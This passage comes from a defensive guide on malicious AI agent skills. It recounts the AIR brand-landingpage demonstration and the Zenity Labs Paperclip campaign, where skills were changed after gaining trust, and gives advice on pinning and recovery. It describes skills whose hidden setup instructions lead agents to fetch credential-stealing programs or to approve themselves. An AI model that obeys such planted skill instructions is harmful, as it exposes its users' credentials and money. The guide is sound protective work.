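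A confirmation rate also depends on what counts as malicious. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) scanned about 134,000 skills and reviewed 359 that their detector flagged. They confirmed 131 as malicious, or 211 counting tools for attacking other systems, which might not threaten the person who installs them. The paper reports a precision of 83%, but the two counts are 36% and 59% of the skills reviewed.

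### Reading a skill before installing it

A scan is best used to identify skills that need a closer look, and passing one isn't enough reason to install a skill. For a small skill such as invoice-sorter, the bookkeeper or a technical colleague can read the whole folder and check whether each step serves the advertised task. Sorting invoices doesn't require an extra program, an outside address or a change to the agent's settings. If the skill includes any of these, the bookkeeper can look for another one without proving that this one is malicious.

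A reviewer has to read more than SKILL.md and follow every reference, including those to other skills. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign in which the SKILL.md files contained ordinary instructions and the harmful ones were in a secondary setup document. Some of the skills contained no harmful instructions themselves but referred the agent to another skill that did.

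She should also check who published the skill. The attacker used a GitHub account with almost the same name as the real developer's and had copied the developer's entire project. A comparison with the repository might have been reassuring, because most of the code and documentation was genuine.

An agent can help read a skill's files, but a hostile skill may include instructions for the agent to approve it. It is safer to use a separate session with no tools, memory or credentials, and to ask for a list of every outside address, program and file the skill uses. A reviewer can check that list against the skill's files more easily than a verdict on whether the skill is safe.

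### Why approval doesn't carry over

A skill can change after approval, either in its own files or in the outside pages it relies on. Both kinds of change happened in the summer of 2026.

For its June demonstration, in which it rewrote a documentation page, the security firm AIR used a skill called brand-landingpage, which was presented as a way to build a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the published file and found setup instructions that would be normal for any new tool. The only problem was that the documentation address belonged to AIR, not Google.

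According to The Hacker News (2026), every scanner that AIR tried marked the skill as safe. The skill collected only users' email addresses. The count of about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts, comes from AIR, which sells protection against such attacks. Hoppe independently confirmed that the skill's file was still on GitHub in September.

Popularity was no more reliable than the scans as a sign that a skill was safe. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that AIR submitted the skill to a marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, earned by its other skills. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR found about 17,800 skills that rely on outside instructions, with 6.7 million installations in total.

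In the campaign that Zenity Labs found, the attacker changed the files themselves. The skills were copies of those for Paperclip, a popular AI tool.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 July | The copied skills appeared on skills.sh, with no malicious changes |
| 6 July | The attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository |
| 11 July | The attacker added harmful setup instructions to the skills, which were already on the site's trending list |
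| 30 July | The attacker added code that ran automatically when someone installed the project |
| 1–2 August | Zenity Labs discovered the campaign, and the platforms removed the skills |

A careful reviewer who read the skill files on 5 July would have found nothing wrong. By 11 July the skills had thousands of recorded installations, which made the malicious version look established. The 1.7 million total covers installations across the whole family of skills, so it can count one person several times. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people the campaign affected.

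The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI. Security researchers spotted one in less than two hours and the other within an hour, while the malicious skills remained available for three weeks. This suggests that monitoring of skills lags behind monitoring of packages, although the evidence comes from only one attacker. PyPI recorded downloads of both packages until 26 July, so their discovery didn't immediately end the risk.

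Zenity Labs found the skills by running them in a contained environment and saw them download a program that collected credentials. Zenity (2026) announced a free service that tests skills this way and reported dozens of other malicious skills, some of which alter the agent's configuration. Running a skill can reveal a download that isn't in its files. But it shows only what happens in that run, so an outside page that is harmless on the day of the test will pass.

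Someone else can also take over a skill without its author publishing an update. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that depended on seven abandoned GitHub repositories whose names a stranger could have claimed. Anyone who claimed one could have supplied new files under the old listing. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent this and told the registries. Among the affected skills on skills.sh, the median had 25 downloads, but one had 2,032.

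### Pinning, hashes and renewed review

Pinning a skill means keeping it at one exact version until someone approves another. A version number alone is a weak pin because a publisher may be able to replace the files without changing the number. A content hash is stronger. When the bookkeeper approves invoice-sorter, a tool calculates a fingerprint of the entire folder:

*h*₀ = hash(all files at approval)

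Before each session, the tool recalculates the hash and refuses to load the skill if it differs from *h*₀. The hash has to cover scripts and reference documents as well as SKILL.md. The tool and the stored hash have to be somewhere the agent can't write, because a compromised skill could otherwise replace both the files and the hash.

Pinning the Paperclip skills to their 5 July version would have blocked the harmful setup instructions added on 11 July. Someone who first pinned the skills on 12 July would have kept the malicious version, because a matching hash shows only that the skills haven't changed since they were pinned.

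Pinning wouldn't have helped against AIR's skill either, because its files stayed the same while the outside page changed. If a skill needs outside documentation, the bookkeeper can save a reviewed copy in the folder, where the hash covers it, and change the instructions to use that copy. Blocking network access then stops the skill from fetching a newer version. Any program the skill installs needs its own pin.

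Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that registries keep snapshots that nobody can alter, verify publishers more strictly and stop strangers from reusing abandoned names. ClawHub already distributes its own copies of skills, while skills.sh sends users to GitHub for the files.

Pinning means the bookkeeper doesn't receive corrections automatically, including security fixes, so she needs a way to approve new versions. A comparison tool can show her which lines have changed, so a correction to the date format takes a minute to check. She should check a new outside address, a new program or a request for wider access as carefully as she would in a new skill. The whole folder still needs a fresh scan, because one changed line can make an old script dangerous, as the diagnostic report example suggests.

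Waiting before installing an update also helps if other people are checking it for problems in the meantime. A one-week delay would have been long enough for the PyPI packages but too short for the Paperclip skills. An update that fixes a flaw attackers are already using shouldn't wait, though it still needs a review. If a skill replaces its own files, as Moltbook's heartbeat did, the user has to disable that feature for pinning a version to work.

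### Removing a skill that may have done harm

If the bookkeeper no longer wants a harmless skill, she only needs to delete its folder. If the skill may have been malicious, she has to apply the uninstall test and look for anything still active after the skill is removed. Zenity Labs tells users to treat both the agent and the computer as compromised if the malicious code ran, and to replace credentials if they can't rule out that it ran.

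The bookkeeper should assume that the attacker's program ran, because that is difficult to rule out on an ordinary laptop. Zenity Labs suggests searching network logs for contact with the attacker's server, but she probably has no such logs. Failing to find the program wouldn't show that it never ran, since the one downloaded in the Paperclip campaign was deleted after running.

Zenity Labs doesn't cover payment accounts in its advice. The order below starts with the losses that are hardest to reverse.

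| Step | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|
| 1. Revoke the agent's spending authority from a clean device | A thief may be making payments already, and some are final |
| 2. Move funds to new keys | Nobody can cancel a stolen private key |
| 3. Isolate the computer | Hidden programs can't send more data or receive new instructions |
| 4. Compare the computer and agent with a known good copy | The attacker can no longer make changes remotely during the search |
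| 5. Rebuild if any doubt remains | A comparison can miss something |
| 6. Replace the remaining credentials | An infected computer could leak the new ones too |

**Revoking spending authority.** A clean device is one that has never run the agent or the skill, such as the bookkeeper's phone. If the agent could read her email, she should first change her email password and end all other email sessions, because an attacker with access to the inbox could approve payments or reset her other accounts. Then she freezes the agent's card, deletes its exchange keys, and cancels any automatic top-ups. For a wallet service, she ends every session and revokes old allowances. Calling the bank at this stage gives it the best chance of stopping a payment that hasn't cleared.

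**Moving funds.** This step applies to any wallet whose private key or recovery phrase the agent could reach, even if the skill had nothing to do with money. The bookkeeper creates a new wallet with a new recovery phrase on the clean device and transfers the balance to it. Creating another account from the old phrase wouldn't help, because the thief could generate the same account. She should move the largest balances first, since the thief may be emptying the wallet at the same time.

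**Isolating the computer.** There is a good case for disconnecting the laptop first if it takes only a second, because that stops a hidden program from spending through the laptop or copying more files. But the thief can still use a key that has already been copied, so the bookkeeper should secure the money before investigating the laptop. She also needs to stop any copies of the agent running in the cloud or on another computer, since disconnecting the laptop doesn't stop them.

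**Comparing with a known good copy.** The copy has to date from before the skill was installed. The comparison covers the computer's startup items, scheduled jobs, services, shell settings and login keys, and the agent's settings, hooks, instruction files, memory, schedules and other skills. Hashes quickly show which files have changed, but a person has to read the changes in files that change every day, such as the agent's memory. The agent shouldn't do the comparison, because it would load memory and instructions that the attacker may have altered.

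A program with administrator rights could hide files from anyone using the infected system. A technician can avoid this by reading the laptop's disk from another computer. Copying the disk first also preserves evidence for the bank or the police. Neither step can show whether a program copied the bookkeeper's passwords and then removed itself.

**Rebuilding.** If the skill had administrator rights, if it ran an unknown program, or if no good copy exists, it is safer to erase the laptop and reinstall the operating system. The bookkeeper can then restore her documents from a backup, but she should leave out the agent's configuration folder, which could bring back a planted hook or note. She should reinstall programs from their official sources. Rebuilding might take a day of her time, a small loss compared with the $20,000 in the firm's account.

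Rebuilding the machine doesn't clean anything stored elsewhere. The agent's memory may be in an online account, and a shared project may contain altered settings that restart the attack when someone opens the project. Whoever rebuilds the machine has to check both before reconnecting the agent, and warn colleagues who use the same projects.

**Replacing credentials.** The program in the Paperclip campaign searched 127 locations on a Mac or Linux computer, including those for cloud accounts, databases and AI tool settings. The bookkeeper should therefore replace every credential that the agent could reach, not just those that the skill was supposed to use. She does this from the clean device or the rebuilt laptop, and cancels each old key after creating its replacement. If an old key can cause serious harm, she should cancel it immediately, even if some of her software stops working until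 she has a new one.

Changing a password may not cut off a malicious skill. Unit 42 warns that such a skill can act through sessions in which the agent is already logged in, and some services keep those sessions open after a password change. The user should end them separately.

When the bookkeeper starts using an agent again, she should give it a new payment account with a low cap. A thief may wait weeks before using what the skill copied, so she should keep checking the firm's statements. She should also phone a supplier on a number she already had before accepting any change to its bank details.
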